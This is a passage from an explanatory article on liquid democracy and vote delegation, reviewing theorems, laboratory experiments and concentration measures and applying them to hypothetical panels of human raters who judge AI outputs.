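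In a network of any shape, delegation does no harm if competences stay away from 0 and 1 and the number of delegated votes is well below the square root of the panel's size. The number of correct votes under direct voting already varies by roughly that square root, so moving far fewer votes seldom changes the majority. The square root of 1,001 is about 32, and in the star network 10 delegations made no visible difference, while 50 did.

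A complete network doesn't protect accuracy if people delegate whenever they can find someone better, with no threshold for doing so. Gilbert and colleagues give an example in which everyone is connected and has a competence of 0.6, except for one person whose competence is 1 or 0.4, depending on a later public signal. That person's average is 0.7, so everyone else delegates to them, and accuracy falls from nearly 100 percent to 70 percent. Gilbert and colleagues present this as a danger of judging people by their average competence, but the loss doesn't depend on the signal, since a person whose competence was always 0.7 would attract the same votes and cause the same loss.

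None of these researchers tested their results on people who rate AI outputs. Who knows whom on a rating panel would depend on how the company organises the work. Remote raters who know only their team leader form a star network. A staff directory listing everyone's expertise would bring the panel closer to a complete network, but it would help only if raters spread their votes among many good colleagues instead of all choosing the name at the top.

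## When delegated votes stay spread out

Berinsky and colleagues study how likely a harmful concentration of votes is, rather than whether one is possible in a worst-case network. In their model, anyone can delegate to anyone else, and voters choose at random, with probabilities that may depend on competence.

The model uses two functions. The first, *q*, gives the probability that a voter of a given competence delegates. The second, φ, gives the attractiveness of each possible delegate to that voter. If three colleagues have attractiveness 1, 2 and 3, a voter who delegates picks them with probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. Voters don't need to know anyone's competence, because the functions only describe how competence affects their behaviour.

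Each panel member's competence is also drawn at random, from a distribution that stays the same as the panel grows. Every vote caught in a delegation cycle counts as wrong, which is harsher than LiquidFeedback's treatment of cycles.

"Do no harm" then requires that, for any small loss ε and any small probability δ, there is a panel size beyond which the probability that delegation lowers accuracy by more than ε is below δ. This is compatible with the impossibility theorem because it allows harmful panels as long as they are rare.

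### Two conditions for safe delegation

Berinsky and colleagues prove that delegation does no harm in this sense if two things become almost certain as the panel grows:

- The largest weight grows more slowly than the panel, so its share of the votes shrinks towards zero.
- Average competence, counting each final delegate once for every vote they hold, exceeds the panel's original average by at least some fixed amount.

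Halpern, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *In Defense of Fluid Democracy*, an early version of the same work, write out the proof. It rests on how much the number of correct votes varies by chance. If final delegate *i* has weight *wᵢ* and competence *pᵢ*, and errors are independent, the variance of that number is

variance = Σ *wᵢ*² · *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*).

A delegate with 100 votes contributes 10,000 times as much variance as an equally competent rater with one vote, because all 100 votes are right or wrong together and the weight is therefore squared. Since *p*(1 − *p*) is never more than 1/4, the total variance is at most a quarter of the sum of the squared weights.

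With 10,000 direct votes, the variance is at most 2,500, so the standard deviation is at most 50 votes. If 100 delegates hold 100 votes each, the sum of the squared weights is 1,000,000, and the standard deviation can reach 500 votes. The next table shows how this affects accuracy when everyone who judges has a competence of 0.6.

| Final delegates | Weight of each | Largest possible standard deviation | Accuracy |
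|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 50 votes | Almost 100% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 158 votes | Almost 100% |
| 100 | 100 | 500 votes | 97% |
| 25 | 400 | 1,000 votes | 85% |
| 1 | 10,000 | 5,000 votes | 60% |

On average, 6,000 votes are correct, 1,000 more than half. The number of correct votes rarely falls to half or below when the standard deviation is 158, but it does so fairly often when the standard deviation is 1,000.

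More generally, if nobody holds more than *C* of the *n* votes, the standard deviation is at most ½√(*C*/*n*) as a share of the total. If the largest weight stays at 1 percent of the panel, this limit is 5 percent however many people join. If the largest weight is the square root of the panel's size, the limit falls from 5 percent for 10,000 people to 1.6 percent for a million. This is why the theorem requires the largest weight to grow more slowly than the panel.

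Spreading out the votes does not protect accuracy in every case. If delegation also raises average competence, it can reduce a large panel's accuracy by only a tiny amount. Suppose the rise is four percentage points. If the original average was 0.48 or less, a large panel voting directly is almost certainly wrong, so delegation can hardly make it less accurate. If the original average was above 0.48, the average after delegation is above 0.52, and a large panel in which each voter holds a small share of the votes is almost certainly right.

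By the same argument, delegation produces a large gain when it raises average competence from below one half to above it. Mooers and colleagues find the premise problematic because, with only two possible answers, people who know they are usually wrong could vote for the opposite of what they believe. The objection is weaker for raters fooled by a persuasive wrong answer, since they wouldn't know they were usually wrong. But their errors would probably be correlated, and the proof assumes independent errors.

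### Delegating only to better judges

Whether the two conditions hold depends on how people choose delegates. Berinsky and colleagues prove that both hold under three models of that choice if competence varies continuously across the population.

In the upward model, every voter delegates with the same probability *d*, to someone chosen uniformly at random from the more competent voters. We can see where the votes end up by adding the voters one at a time, starting with the most competent. Each newcomer either judges, starting a new group, or delegates to someone already present and joins that person's group. The newcomer is twice as likely to join a group with twice as many members, so large groups tend to get larger. Mathematicians call this a Pólya urn process, after a model in which balls drop into bins that already hold other balls.

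New groups keep forming, however, and they compete with the old ones. When *t* people are present, the next arrival multiplies the expected size of the most competent voter's group by 1 + *d*/*t*. On a panel of *n* people, that voter's expected weight is therefore

(1 + *d*)(1 + *d*/2)(1 + *d*/3) … (1 + *d*/(*n* − 1)).

This grows roughly as *n* to the power *d*, which is slower than *n* when *d* is below one. The most competent voter's expected share of the votes is as follows.

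| Share who delegate | Panel of 20 | Panel of 1,000 | Panel of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 0.4% | 0.002% |
| 50% | 25% | 3.6% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 77% | 52% | 26% |

The last row satisfies the theorem because the condition on weights concerns only the limit, and the share does eventually go to zero. But the panel may have to be very large before the share is small. When 90 percent of people delegate, one person still holds about a quarter of the votes on a panel of a million.

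The formal guarantee is weaker still. When half the voters delegate, the proof limits the largest weight to slightly more than *n* to the power 0.875, or about 3,200 votes on a panel of 10,000. The expected weight of the most competent voter on such a panel is 113, so the bound probably overstates how concentrated the votes would become.

### Delegating at random, or nearly so

The confidence-based model makes the opposite assumption about delegates. Less competent voters are more likely to delegate, but they pick a delegate at random. This would describe people who have some sense of their own ability but can't judge anyone else's.

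Here the votes spread out because most chains die out quickly. If half of all voters delegate, a person receives half a delegation on average, and each of those delegations brings half a further delegation with it. The average weight of a final delegate is therefore 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2. This is a branching process, and since each step adds less than the one before, very large groups are exponentially unlikely. The largest weight typically grows only from around 25 on a panel of 10,000 to around 45 on a panel of a million.

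Average competence rises even though nobody looks for a competent delegate, because less competent members delegate more often. Suppose half the panel's members each have a competence of 0.5 and delegate 60 percent of the time, while the other half each have 0.7 and delegate 20 percent of the time. The members who still judge have an average competence of 0.63, compared with 0.60 for the whole panel.

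In the general continuous model, everyone is equally likely to delegate, and more competent people are more attractive as delegates. Voters can still choose someone less competent than themselves. *Resilient Liquid Democracy* (2026) says the finding requires independent choices and "only a mild preference" for competent delegates.

The preference has to be mild, meaning that attractiveness has a ceiling that does not rise with the size of the panel. Suppose one person is 50 times as attractive as anyone else. On a panel of 10,000, that person receives about 0.5 percent of the delegations, because the combined attractiveness of the other colleagues is far greater. On a panel of 20, the same person receives about 74 percent, because each voter who delegates has only 18 other colleagues to choose from.

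With that ceiling, the star network from the impossibility theorem does not arise, because new members include candidates for delegation who are about as good as the best existing ones. Berinsky and colleagues extend the result to networks where each voter knows only some of the others, if each voter's acquaintances are chosen at random. Remote raters who all know the same team leader would not meet that requirement.

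A further assumption is that raters choose their delegates independently, which is different from making independent errors. If raters could see who already held the most votes, they might follow one another to the same delegate. Learning can also concentrate influence. *Emergence of opinion leaders in reference networks* (Ito, Ohtsuki and Sasaki, 2018) simulated agents who followed the majority opinion of a few others and replaced those who performed badly. Followers gathered around the ablest agents. The agents consulted several others instead of transferring votes, so the result is weak evidence of how large voting weights would become, but it suggests that a pattern of delegation measured once may not last.

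### Six groups of acquaintances

To find out how people delegate, Berinsky and colleagues ran six experiments in 2022 with 168 participants, in groups of 14 to 50. They recruited in places such as classrooms and company workshops, where people already knew one another at least slightly. Participants answered general questions, such as whether a landmark was in a particular country or how upcoming football matches would end. They did not rate AI outputs.

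Each task had eight yes-or-no questions on one topic. Participants read a description of the topic and chose either to answer all eight questions or to name a colleague who would answer for them. They saw the questions only if they chose to answer. At the end of the session, the experimenters asked everyone to answer the questions they had delegated.

This last step shows how each person would have voted, so the researchers can score the same group with and without delegation. It also lets them estimate how competent the delegators are. Participants might put less effort into questions they have already delegated, which would make delegators look less competent than they are. The researchers compared how long participants spent on their answers with how often they delegated, and concluded that the approach was sound.

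Participants delegated in 505 of 1,096 cases, or 46 percent (given as 47 percent in the article). The rate ranged from 32 to 54 percent across experiments and from 22 to 80 percent across topics, so a single rate would be a poor guide to how often people delegate on any particular topic.

Votes mostly stayed spread out. Among participants who answered directly, 15 percent received one delegation, 6 percent received two, and about 5 percent received five or more. Only four cycles occurred, each between two people. Berinsky and colleagues found no evidence of concentrated power in 31 of 32 instances.

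The exception was one experiment in which a single participant received more than half of the votes and could have settled every question in the task alone. Even in typical cases, the researchers observed that the number of people who controlled half the votes was close to the square root of the group's size. In a group of 25, that is about five people, compared with 12 or 13 under direct voting.

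### Did participants choose well?

More competent participants were less likely to delegate, as the confidence-based model assumes. Berinsky and colleagues sorted competence estimates into four bands and separately fitted a curve to the probability of delegating. The following figures are the curve's values at the average of each band.

| Average competence in the band | Share of participants | Estimated probability of delegating |
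|---|---|---|
| 0.43 | 16% | 61% |
| 0.60 | 32% | 51% |
| 0.75 | 35% | 43% |
| 0.88 | 17% | 36% |

Less competent participants were clearly more likely to delegate, but the correlation was weak (−0.17). More than a third of the most competent participants still delegated their votes, and about two-fifths of the least competent kept theirs. The figures imply an average competence of about 0.67 for everyone and 0.69 for those who answered directly, so self-selection alone raised the average by only about 0.02.

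The choice of delegate should add to that, because participants tended to favour more competent people. Across all bands, the rank correlation between a colleague's competence and the tendency to choose them was 0.17, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. The correlation was strongest among the least and most competent participants, at 0.29 and 0.28. In the two middle bands, which contain two-thirds of the participants, it was 0.12 and 0.11, and neither was significant at the 5 percent level. The estimates of competence are noisy because they come from only eight questions per topic, so the correlations may understate participants' ability to pick good delegates.

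These results support the general continuous model better than the upward one, because participants often delegated to people less competent than themselves. They are also the most direct evidence here that people can find good judges without being told who the good judges are. In the experiments by Mooers and colleagues, by contrast, the experimenters labelled the experts.

Other research gives mixed support to the idea that people know when to rely on someone else. *They don't Know Better than I do* reports five experiments in which participants judged moving dots and could base their final answer on either the display or the distribution of a group's answers. A substantial proportion preferred the display. These participants were more confident but no more accurate, and ignoring the group reduced their accuracy. If unfounded confidence leads raters to keep their votes, those who still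 judge will be no better at it than those who delegate.

The review *Making better decisions in groups* describes an "equality bias", a tendency of small groups to weigh members' opinions equally even when their abilities differ. It adds that ability is hard to assess without earlier interaction or immediate feedback. Strangers therefore have more trouble choosing capable delegates. On a rating panel, equality bias might spread delegations widely, which would keep each delegate's voting weight small but do little to improve the panel's competence.

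People without better information may also rely on group identity. In the social-learning experiments in *Copy the In-group*, when participants observed one other person per round, 71 percent of their agreements were with members of their own group, where 50 percent would indicate no favouritism. The figure fell to 56 percent when they observed four people. Raters who could see only a colleague's country or job title might therefore delegate for reasons unrelated to competence, though copying an answer differs from delegating a vote.

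Feedback appears to help. MIT IDE's *dynamic networks improve remote decision making* describes an experiment in which participants could change which three people they collaborated with. When they received full feedback, influence shifted towards people with better information, and individual errors fell substantially. A company could give raters similar feedback, but only on test items with known answers.

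### Did delegation make the groups more accurate?

Berinsky and colleagues conclude from their theory and experiments together that, under some conditions, liquid democracy is more likely than direct voting to find the truth. Mooers and colleagues are more cautious about the experiments, calling the results encouraging but noting that there are few data points and that delegation did not produce a significantly higher fraction of correct answers than voting by everyone.

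With so few verdicts, a real benefit from delegation could easily produce a statistically insignificant difference. Five groups performed four tasks each and the sixth performed twelve, for a total of 32 combinations of group and task, or 256 questions. (The article's abstract counts 62 delegation graphs.) Suppose the two methods gave different verdicts on 26 of the 256 questions, and delegation was right on 16 of those and wrong on 10. Delegation would then be 2.3 percentage points more accurate, but if a fair coin decided which method was right on each of the 26, delegation would do at least that well 16 percent of the time.

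In theory, delegation should produce a gain of only about that size. In numerical examples with experts of competence 0.7 and other voters between 0.5 and 0.7, Mooers and colleagues found that even the best amount of delegation improved accuracy by only 1 to 3 percent. The experiments are therefore much more informative about how people delegate than about whether delegation improves accuracy.

### A panel of 20

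The guarantee concerns panels that grow without limit, so it may have practical force only when a panel is very large. Suppose delegation raises average competence from 0.48 to 0.52 and nobody holds more than five votes. The panel would need roughly 17,000 votes on the item for the variance bound to reduce the chance of a wrong verdict to about 1 percent. The required number falls quickly as average competence rises, but direct voting then also does well with fewer people.

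The extra variance matters more on a small panel than it does in the theorem. If a share *d* of a large panel delegates, each to a randomly chosen member, the standard deviation of the number of correct votes is 1/(1 − *d*) times its value under direct voting. At the experiments' delegation rate of 47 percent, that factor is 1.9. At the same rate on a panel of 20, where chains can't grow as long, it is about 1.7.

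The estimates below use competences from the experiments but are not themselves experimental results. If 20 raters have an average competence of 0.67 and make independent errors, direct voting is right about 95 percent of the time. If 47 percent of them delegate at random and average competence rises to 0.69, accuracy drops to between 85 and 90 percent. Average competence would have to reach about 0.76 to match direct voting. Raters who favoured better colleagues when delegating would come closer to 0.76, but they would also concentrate their votes more.

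A panel of 20 might also contain only one chemist. The models rely on a growing supply of good judges, and a small panel cannot provide one for every topic. If everyone unsure about a chemistry question knew who the chemist was, they would all delegate to that person, reproducing the star network on a small scale. If they didn't know, they might spread their votes among people who are no better at judging the question than they are.

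A company could get closer to the theorem's conditions by collecting thousands of judgments on each item, but this would be expensive. Most people on a panel that large would also be strangers to one another, and Berinsky and colleagues chose groups of acquaintances because they thought delegation needs some familiarity to be useful.

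## How often people delegate, and abstention as an alternative

A company could tell raters who the experts are so that they don't have to search for a good judge. But in experiments by Mooers and colleagues, the groups that delegated too much already knew who the experts were. The experiments also tested abstention, in which a voter declines to judge without giving the vote to anyone, and people used it more sensibly than delegation.

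### A model with known experts

In the model, everyone knows who the experts are and that each expert has the same competence, *p*. Each of the other voters has a competence between one half and *p*, known only to that voter. All voters want the correct verdict, and their errors are independent. A voter who prefers not to judge passes the vote to a randomly chosen expert under the delegation rule, or leaves it uncast under the abstention rule. A coin flip settles ties.

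Mooers and colleagues look for equilibria, sets of choices in which nobody could do better by changing only their own choice. In every equilibrium they consider, the experts vote, and each non-expert judges when their competence is above a cutoff and opts out when it is below. No delegation cycles arise, because experts never delegate.

Their theorem is that some equilibrium with delegation is always more accurate than direct voting. It holds for any finite group with at least two non-experts, any number of experts, and any continuous distribution of competences between one half and *p*. The argument has three steps:

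1. Everyone has the same goal, so the cutoff that makes the group most accurate is an equilibrium. If a voter could do better by deviating from it, the group could too.
2. Direct voting is not an equilibrium. Take someone who is barely better than a coin flip, in a group with an odd number of members. Their vote matters only when the others are evenly split, and it is then right about half the time. A randomly chosen expert is right more often than that, even when the others are split, so this person should delegate.
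3. The most accurate equilibrium must therefore involve some delegation, and it must beat direct voting.

The second step fails for abstention. If the same person abstains, a coin flip breaks the tie, which is no better than their own guess. Direct voting can then be an equilibrium, and it is sometimes more accurate than every equilibrium with abstention. Suppose a group of three has one expert with a competence of 0.7 and two others whose competences average 0.65 and are mostly close to 0.7. Direct voting is right 74 percent of the time. In the only equilibrium with abstention, both others abstain, and the expert alone is right 70 percent of the time.

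The guarantee also covers abstention when the group has an even number of members. The side with a one-vote lead is more likely to be right, and a nearly random vote can turn that lead into a tie, so the least competent voters should abstain.

The theorem shows that a good equilibrium exists, but voters may not reach it. In a group of five with one expert, everyone else delegating to the expert is also an equilibrium, because once three people have done so, the expert holds four votes and the last person's choice can't change the outcome.

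### How much delegation is best

For their first experiment, Mooers and colleagues gave experts a competence of 0.7 and spread the others' competence evenly between 0.5 and 0.7. They calculated the following values in advance, using the best equilibrium for each rule.

| | Group of 5, with 1 expert | Group of 15, with 3 experts |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of direct voting | 71.7% | 83.2% |
| Accuracy with delegation | 73.1% | 84.3% |
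| Accuracy with abstention | 72.4% | 84.9% |
| Share of non-experts who should delegate | 22% | 16% |
| Share of non-experts who should abstain | 40% | 40% |

People should delegate only if they are right less than 54.3 percent of the time in the small group, or 53.2 percent in the large one. Someone who is right 55 percent of the time should therefore keep their vote, even though they could give it to someone who is right 70 percent of the time. The cutoff for abstention is higher, at about 58 percent in both groups, so more people should abstain than delegate.

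To see where the difference comes from, suppose a group of five has an expert with a competence of 0.7 and four others with competences of 0.54, 0.58, 0.62 and 0.66, and the least competent opt out first.

| Members who opt out | Expert's share of votes if they delegate | Expert's share if they abstain | Accuracy if they delegate | Accuracy if they abstain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 71.8% | 71.8% |
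| 1 | 40% | 25% | 73.3% | 70.5% |
| 2 | 60% | 33% | 70.0% | 73.2% |
| 3 | 80% | 50% | 70.0% | 68.0% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% | 70.0% | 70.0% |

In a group of five, one delegation to the expert helps, but a second gives the expert a majority of the votes. If two people abstain instead, the expert's share rises only to a third, and the other two voters can still outvote the expert. However, abstention can cause ties in a group this small. If one or three people abstain, an even number of votes remains, and a coin flip sometimes decides the outcome.

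Strnad explains the difference by noting that abstaining has the same effect as dividing one's vote among everyone who does vote, in proportion to the votes they already cast. If two of five people abstain, the outcome is the same as if each of the other three had received an extra two-thirds of a vote. The expert therefore gains influence relative to the people who abstained, but not relative to the other voters.

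Delegation can concentrate votes in one person by chance, even when there are no experts. *Vote Delegation with Unknown Preferences* (2021) gives an example in which two of five voters delegate at random to the other three. If both votes go to the same person, that person has three votes and decides alone. If each voter has a 60 percent chance of being right, the group then also has a 60 percent chance, compared with 64.8 percent if the two had abstained. If the votes go to different people, any two of the three remaining voters form a majority, so the outcome is the same as with abstention. Delegation in this example is therefore never better than abstention.

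Mistakes also do more harm under delegation than under abstention. In the group of fifteen, Mooers and colleagues found that the range of cutoffs that improved on direct voting was half as wide for delegation as for abstention. The largest possible loss from delegation was more than six times the largest possible gain.

These calculations treat competence as fixed, although raters can often become more accurate by spending longer on an item. Mooers and colleagues examine a three-voter example in which non-experts can pay to become as well informed as the expert. They find that delegation saves the non-experts this expense but leaves the group with less information, and that the additional errors can outweigh the savings.

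### The laboratory experiment

Mooers and colleagues recruited 300 people, mostly undergraduates, and ran the sessions over Zoom. In each round, a computer placed a prize in a green or purple box and sent each participant a message naming one colour and the probability that the message was right. That probability was 70 percent for experts and between 50 and 70 percent for everyone else. Instead of voting for a box, non-experts could delegate in some rounds and abstain in others. The computer chose new experts at random every round, and afterwards participants learned where the prize was and how many votes each box had received.

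Participants delegated two to three and a half times as often as they would have in the best equilibrium, but abstained about as often as they should have. Non-experts whose messages were at least 65 percent reliable should have voted under either rule. In groups of five, however, they delegated more than 37 percent of the time and abstained 9 percent of the time. In groups of fifteen, they delegated 27 percent of the time and abstained 13 percent of the time.

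The equilibrium in which everyone delegates doesn't explain this. Only 7 of the 90 participants in the small delegation groups always delegated, and in the large groups no such equilibrium exists, because a single vote can matter when the three experts disagree. Participants also weren't responding sensibly to one another, since a voter should delegate less when others delegate more.

The effect on accuracy is much less certain. The experiment had two versions, each with two group sizes, giving four comparisons. Delegation was less accurate than direct voting in three of them, while abstention was at least as accurate in all four. None of the differences was statistically significant. Delegation and direct voting produced the same verdict more than 70 percent of the time, which left few decisions that could reveal a difference in accuracy.

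Mooers and colleagues therefore used bootstrapping, which simulates new data by drawing repeatedly from the existing data, to simulate the whole experiment 100,000 times. In each simulation, they checked whether delegation or direct voting was right more often, counting only the decisions on which the two disagreed. Direct voting did better in 70 percent of the simulations for groups of five and in 67 percent for groups of fifteen. In the same kind of comparison, direct voting did better than abstention in only 44 percent of the simulations for groups of five and 31 percent for groups of fifteen.

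These percentages are shares of replications, not accuracy rates, and the margins behind them are small. In the most common result for groups of five, direct voting was right in 54 percent of the disagreements and delegation in 46 percent. The two rules disagreed on about a quarter of all decisions, so their overall accuracy differed by about 2 percentage points. Bootstrapping also reuses the same participants' choices, so it can't make up for a shortage of data. The 70 percent figure averages 85 percent in one version of the experiment and 55 percent in the other, and the second figure is barely distinguishable from an even split.

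The experiment is therefore good evidence that people delegate too much, but weak evidence that this made their groups less accurate. It also doesn't test delegation chains. The experimenters assigned the experts and didn't let them delegate, so no vote could move more than once.

### The moving-dots experiment

Outside a laboratory, people seldom know their own competence as a percentage. Mooers and colleagues suspected that the explicit numbers might have encouraged delegation, so they ran a second experiment without them. They showed 550 people recruited online 300 moving dots for one second at a time. Only 5 percent of the dots (3 percent in the largest groups) moved together to the left or right, and the rest moved at random. Participants reported which way they thought the dots were moving and then chose whether to vote or opt out.

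Half of the participants could delegate and the other half could abstain. Each half formed twelve groups of 5, six groups of 15 and one group of 125. The experts were the most accurate fifth of each group over the previous 40 tasks, and they had to vote. Participants did not judge AI outputs, but this experiment is closer to rating them than the first one was, because participants judged something themselves and could only guess their own reliability.

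People again delegated more often than others abstained, by over 20 percentage points. Direct voting was the most accurate rule in the data, abstention was nearly as accurate, and delegation was the least accurate. Accuracy rose from about 65 percent in groups of 5 to between 90 and 95 percent in groups of 125. The following table gives the results of another 100,000 simulated replications, again counting only decisions on which the rules disagreed.

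| Group size | Replications in which direct voting did better than delegation | Replications in which direct voting did better than abstention |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 87% | 58% |
| 15 | 97% | 69% |
| 125 | 95% | 48% |

The case against delegation is stronger here than in the first experiment, although the last row is based on one group for each rule. Direct voting and abstention are nearly even for groups of 5 and 125.

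Part of the problem was that the experts in groups of 5 and 15 were right only 63 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for the other participants. Participants estimated their own accuracy well on average, but they thought the experts were right 71 percent of the time. Someone who scores in the top fifth over 40 hard tasks has usually been lucky as well as able, and the luck doesn't carry over to the next task.

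This misjudgment strongly affects whether delegation looks sensible. Suppose an expert and four others, each with a competence of 0.58, make independent errors.

| Others who delegate | Accuracy if the expert's competence is 0.63 | Accuracy if it is 0.71, as participants believed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.5% | 69.4% |
| One | 65.6% | 71.4% |
| Two or more | 63.0% | 71.0% |

Even one delegation did harm in a group like this because the experts were not as good as participants thought. If they had been, any amount of delegation would have helped. A company could cause people to overestimate experts in the same way by giving that label to its top-scoring raters after a short test.

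### Why people delegate so much

Overestimating the experts can't fully explain why people delegate so often. In the first experiment, participants knew exactly how good the experts were and still delegated too much. In the second, delegation remained much more common than abstention after Mooers and colleagues adjusted for participants' beliefs about their own accuracy and the experts'.

Two possible explanations for excessive delegation don't fit the evidence well. In the first experiment, people abstained about as often as they should, but they would have abstained too little if they saw abstention as cowardly and delegation as responsible. Mooers and colleagues also found very little sign that participants delegated less after learning that many others had delegated in the previous round. Participants should have done so if they were delegating because they thought too many poorly informed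 people were voting and wanted to strengthen the experts against them.

They favour two other explanations, but present both as conjectures. People may not appreciate how much information a group loses when one person casts many votes, or they may compare themselves only with the expert, as a member of the nine-rater panel might. Anyone making that comparison would delegate if their competence were below 0.7, which fits the high rate of delegation among participants with reliable messages. People are less likely to make this mistake when they consider abstaining, because they naturally ask who will vote instead.

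If this is right, the wording of the option could matter on a rating platform. A button that sends an item to an expert could lead raters to compare themselves with one person, while a button that skips the item leaves the decision to the remaining raters. None of these experiments compared different wordings of the same option, so this is only a plausible extension.

People can also delegate too little. *Voting Choice* (Malenko and Malenko, 2025) models investors who can either vote their own shares or leave the votes to a fund manager. When investors have different preferences, they keep too many votes, because they put their own preferences ahead of the manager's better information. Participants in the box and dot experiments had no such reason to keep their votes, since everyone in a group wanted the same verdict.

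### Casting part of a vote

All-or-nothing abstention is a blunt tool. It treats someone just below the cutoff as worthless and someone just above it as the equal of an expert. Strnad proposes partial abstention, in which each voter casts only a fraction of a vote. If errors are independent, the group reaches the optimal weights when each voter casts

fraction = log(*pᵢ* / (1 − *pᵢ*)) / log(*p*\* / (1 − *p*\*)),

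where *pᵢ* is the voter's own competence and *p*\* is the highest competence in the group. In the box experiment, where *p*\* was 0.7, the fractions would be as follows.

| Competence | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction of a vote to cast | 0 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.73 | 1 |

With partial abstention, no votes are transferred, so nobody casts more than one, and every judgment better than a guess still has some weight. The group of five with competences from 0.54 to 0.7 would be right 73.7 percent of the time with partial abstention, compared with at best 73.3 percent with delegation and 73.2 percent with full abstention. Partial abstention would also give the nine-rater panel its optimal weights.

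Voters need to know only their own competence and the highest competence in the group. Strnad shows that they can replace the highest competence with an agreed number that is probably too high. If a company announced 0.95, for example, a rater with a competence of 0.6 would cast 0.14 of a vote and one with 0.75 would cast 0.37. The better rater's vote would still count 2.7 times as much, which is the right ratio. The rule would underweight only raters with a competence above 0.95.

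Delegation could in principle reach the same weights if voters could split their votes among several people. Strnad proves that three rounds are enough, provided that voters know the exact competence of some of the others, that these acquaintances link the whole group, and that everyone can see how everyone else delegated. Partial abstention requires far less. A rater might know their own error rate but is unlikely to know their colleagues' error rates exactly.

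Even knowing one's own competence is hard. In the dots experiment, participants' actual accuracy had no statistically significant relationship with whether they opted out. People who misjudged themselves like this would also cast the wrong fractions of their votes, and overconfident raters would cast too large a fraction. A company with good test records could calculate the fractions itself, but it would then be weighting raters by their record and leaving them no decision to make. Mooers and colleagues tested full abstention, but nobody has yet tested whether people can use partial abstention well.

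### When voters can either delegate or abstain

Mooers and colleagues never offered participants delegation and abstention at the same time. Dhillon, Kotsialou and colleagues (2023), in *Information Aggregation with Delegation of Votes*, study voters who can judge, abstain or delegate, and are more optimistic about delegation. Their model also includes partisans, who vote for the same side whatever the evidence.

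Dhillon and colleagues prove that when voters can vote, abstain or delegate, the best equilibrium is at least as accurate as the best one without delegation. The argument is simple when everyone knows who the partisans are and how competent the others are. Partisans vote for their side under either system. The remaining voters share a goal, so their best combination of choices is an equilibrium. Allowing delegation removes none of their earlier choices, so their best result can't get worse. Dhillon and colleagues extend the result to voters who know only their own type, even though such voters may unwittingly delegate to a partisan. Mooers and colleagues report that a 2025 version of the work also includes a proof that delegation makes a group without partisans strictly more accurate if competences differ enough.

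Delegation has an advantage over abstention when some voters are partisans, who vote the same way regardless of the facts. Suppose that three of eight raters carelessly mark every answer as correct, one expert is right 90 percent of the time, and the other four can only guess. If the four abstain, the careless raters outnumber the expert three to one, and the panel accepts every wrong answer. If the four delegate to the expert, the expert has five votes against three, so the panel is also right 90 percent of the time.

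The panel could achieve the same accuracy without delegation, but only if exactly three of the four guessers marked every answer as incorrect, to cancel out the careless raters, and the fourth abstained. Since all four are in the same position, they would have to agree on who abstains. Dhillon and colleagues prove more generally that when at least one voter is well enough informed, delegation makes the best outcome easy to find. Voters rule out choices that can never do better than some alternative, then do the same once more with the choices that remain. Without delegation, this reasoning doesn't lead them to a single outcome.

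The same model has bad equilibria in which too many people delegate to too few, and these can be less accurate than the best equilibrium under direct voting. Allowing delegation therefore raises the best result a panel could achieve but doesn't guarantee that the panel will achieve it. The box experiment suggests that people will often fall short of that result when the experts are only moderately better than everyone else. Dhillon and colleagues expect delegation to perform better in experiments where one voter is much better informed than the rest, but neither experiment by Mooers and colleagues included such a voter.

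## Measuring concentration in systems that have used delegation

In laboratory studies, researchers choose the groups, the questions and often the experts. A German political party, dozens of blockchain organisations and Google have let people delegate as they liked, in some cases for years. In some of these systems, votes became concentrated among a few delegates, though how few depends on the measure used.

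### Four measures on one panel

In an example panel of nine raters, Ana delegates to Ben, Ben to Chloe and Chloe to Dev, as before. Eli delegates to Farah, while Gus, Hana and Ivo judge for themselves. The final delegates are Dev, with a weight of 4, Farah, with a weight of 2, and Gus, Hana and Ivo, with a weight of 1 each. A majority is five votes.

The simplest measure is the largest share of the votes held by one delegate. Dev has the largest, with four of the nine votes, or 44 percent. Another measure, which blockchain researchers call the Nakamoto coefficient, is the smallest number of delegates who together control half the votes. Here that number is two, because Dev and Farah hold six of the nine.

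The effective number of raters takes everyone's share into account. If *sᵢ* is the share of the votes that final delegate *i* casts, then

effective number = 1 / Σ *sᵢ*².

For this panel it is 81/23, or about 3.5. The formula comes from the variance used earlier to study large panels. When raters are equally competent and make independent errors, that variance is proportional to Σ *sᵢ*², which is 1/*N* for *N* raters with one vote each. This panel's average vote is therefore as noisy as that of three or four such raters with one vote each. Shared errors would reduce the number further.

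Voting power is the chance that one person's vote changes the outcome. The best-known version, the Banzhaf index, assumes everyone else votes by flipping a fair coin. The other four final delegates can then vote in 16 equally likely ways, and Dev's vote decides the verdict in all but the two where those four agree. Dev's power is therefore 14/16, or 0.88. Farah's two votes decide it only if Dev is on one side and Gus, Hana and Ivo are all on the other, which happens in 2 of 16 cases.

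| Measure | Direct voting | With the delegations above | If Gus also delegates to Dev |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest share of the weight | 11% | 44% | 56% |
| Fewest delegates who control half the votes | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Effective number of raters | 9 | 3.5 | 2.6 |
| Dev's voting power | 0.27 | 0.88 | 1 |
| Farah's voting power | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0 |

Weight is a poor measure of power on this panel. Farah has twice Gus's weight but the same power, since each can change the verdict in 2 of 16 cases. Dev has twice Farah's weight but seven times her power. If Gus delegates to Dev, the effective number falls by less than one, but Dev alone then decides the verdict.

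The effective number also slightly overstates the panel's accuracy. If each rater is right 60 percent of the time, the panel with weights of 4, 2, 1, 1 and 1 is right 63.6 percent of the time. Three equal raters would be right 64.8 percent of the time, and all nine voting directly would be right 73.3 percent of the time. When one person holds nearly half the votes, the largest share is a better warning than the effective number.

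The coin-flip assumption also affects the result. If the other four final delegates are each right 90 percent of the time, they usually agree, and Dev can change the verdict on only 34 percent of items. A heavily weighted delegate therefore has the most power over the items that the rest of the panel finds hard.

### Power along a chain

These measures give Ana, Ben and Chloe no power, although Chloe could take away three of Dev's four votes by judging the item herself. *Power in Liquid Democracy* (Zhang and Grossi, 2020) extends the Banzhaf index to people who delegate. In this version, a vote counts towards a group's total only if the group includes the voter, the final delegate and everyone between them.

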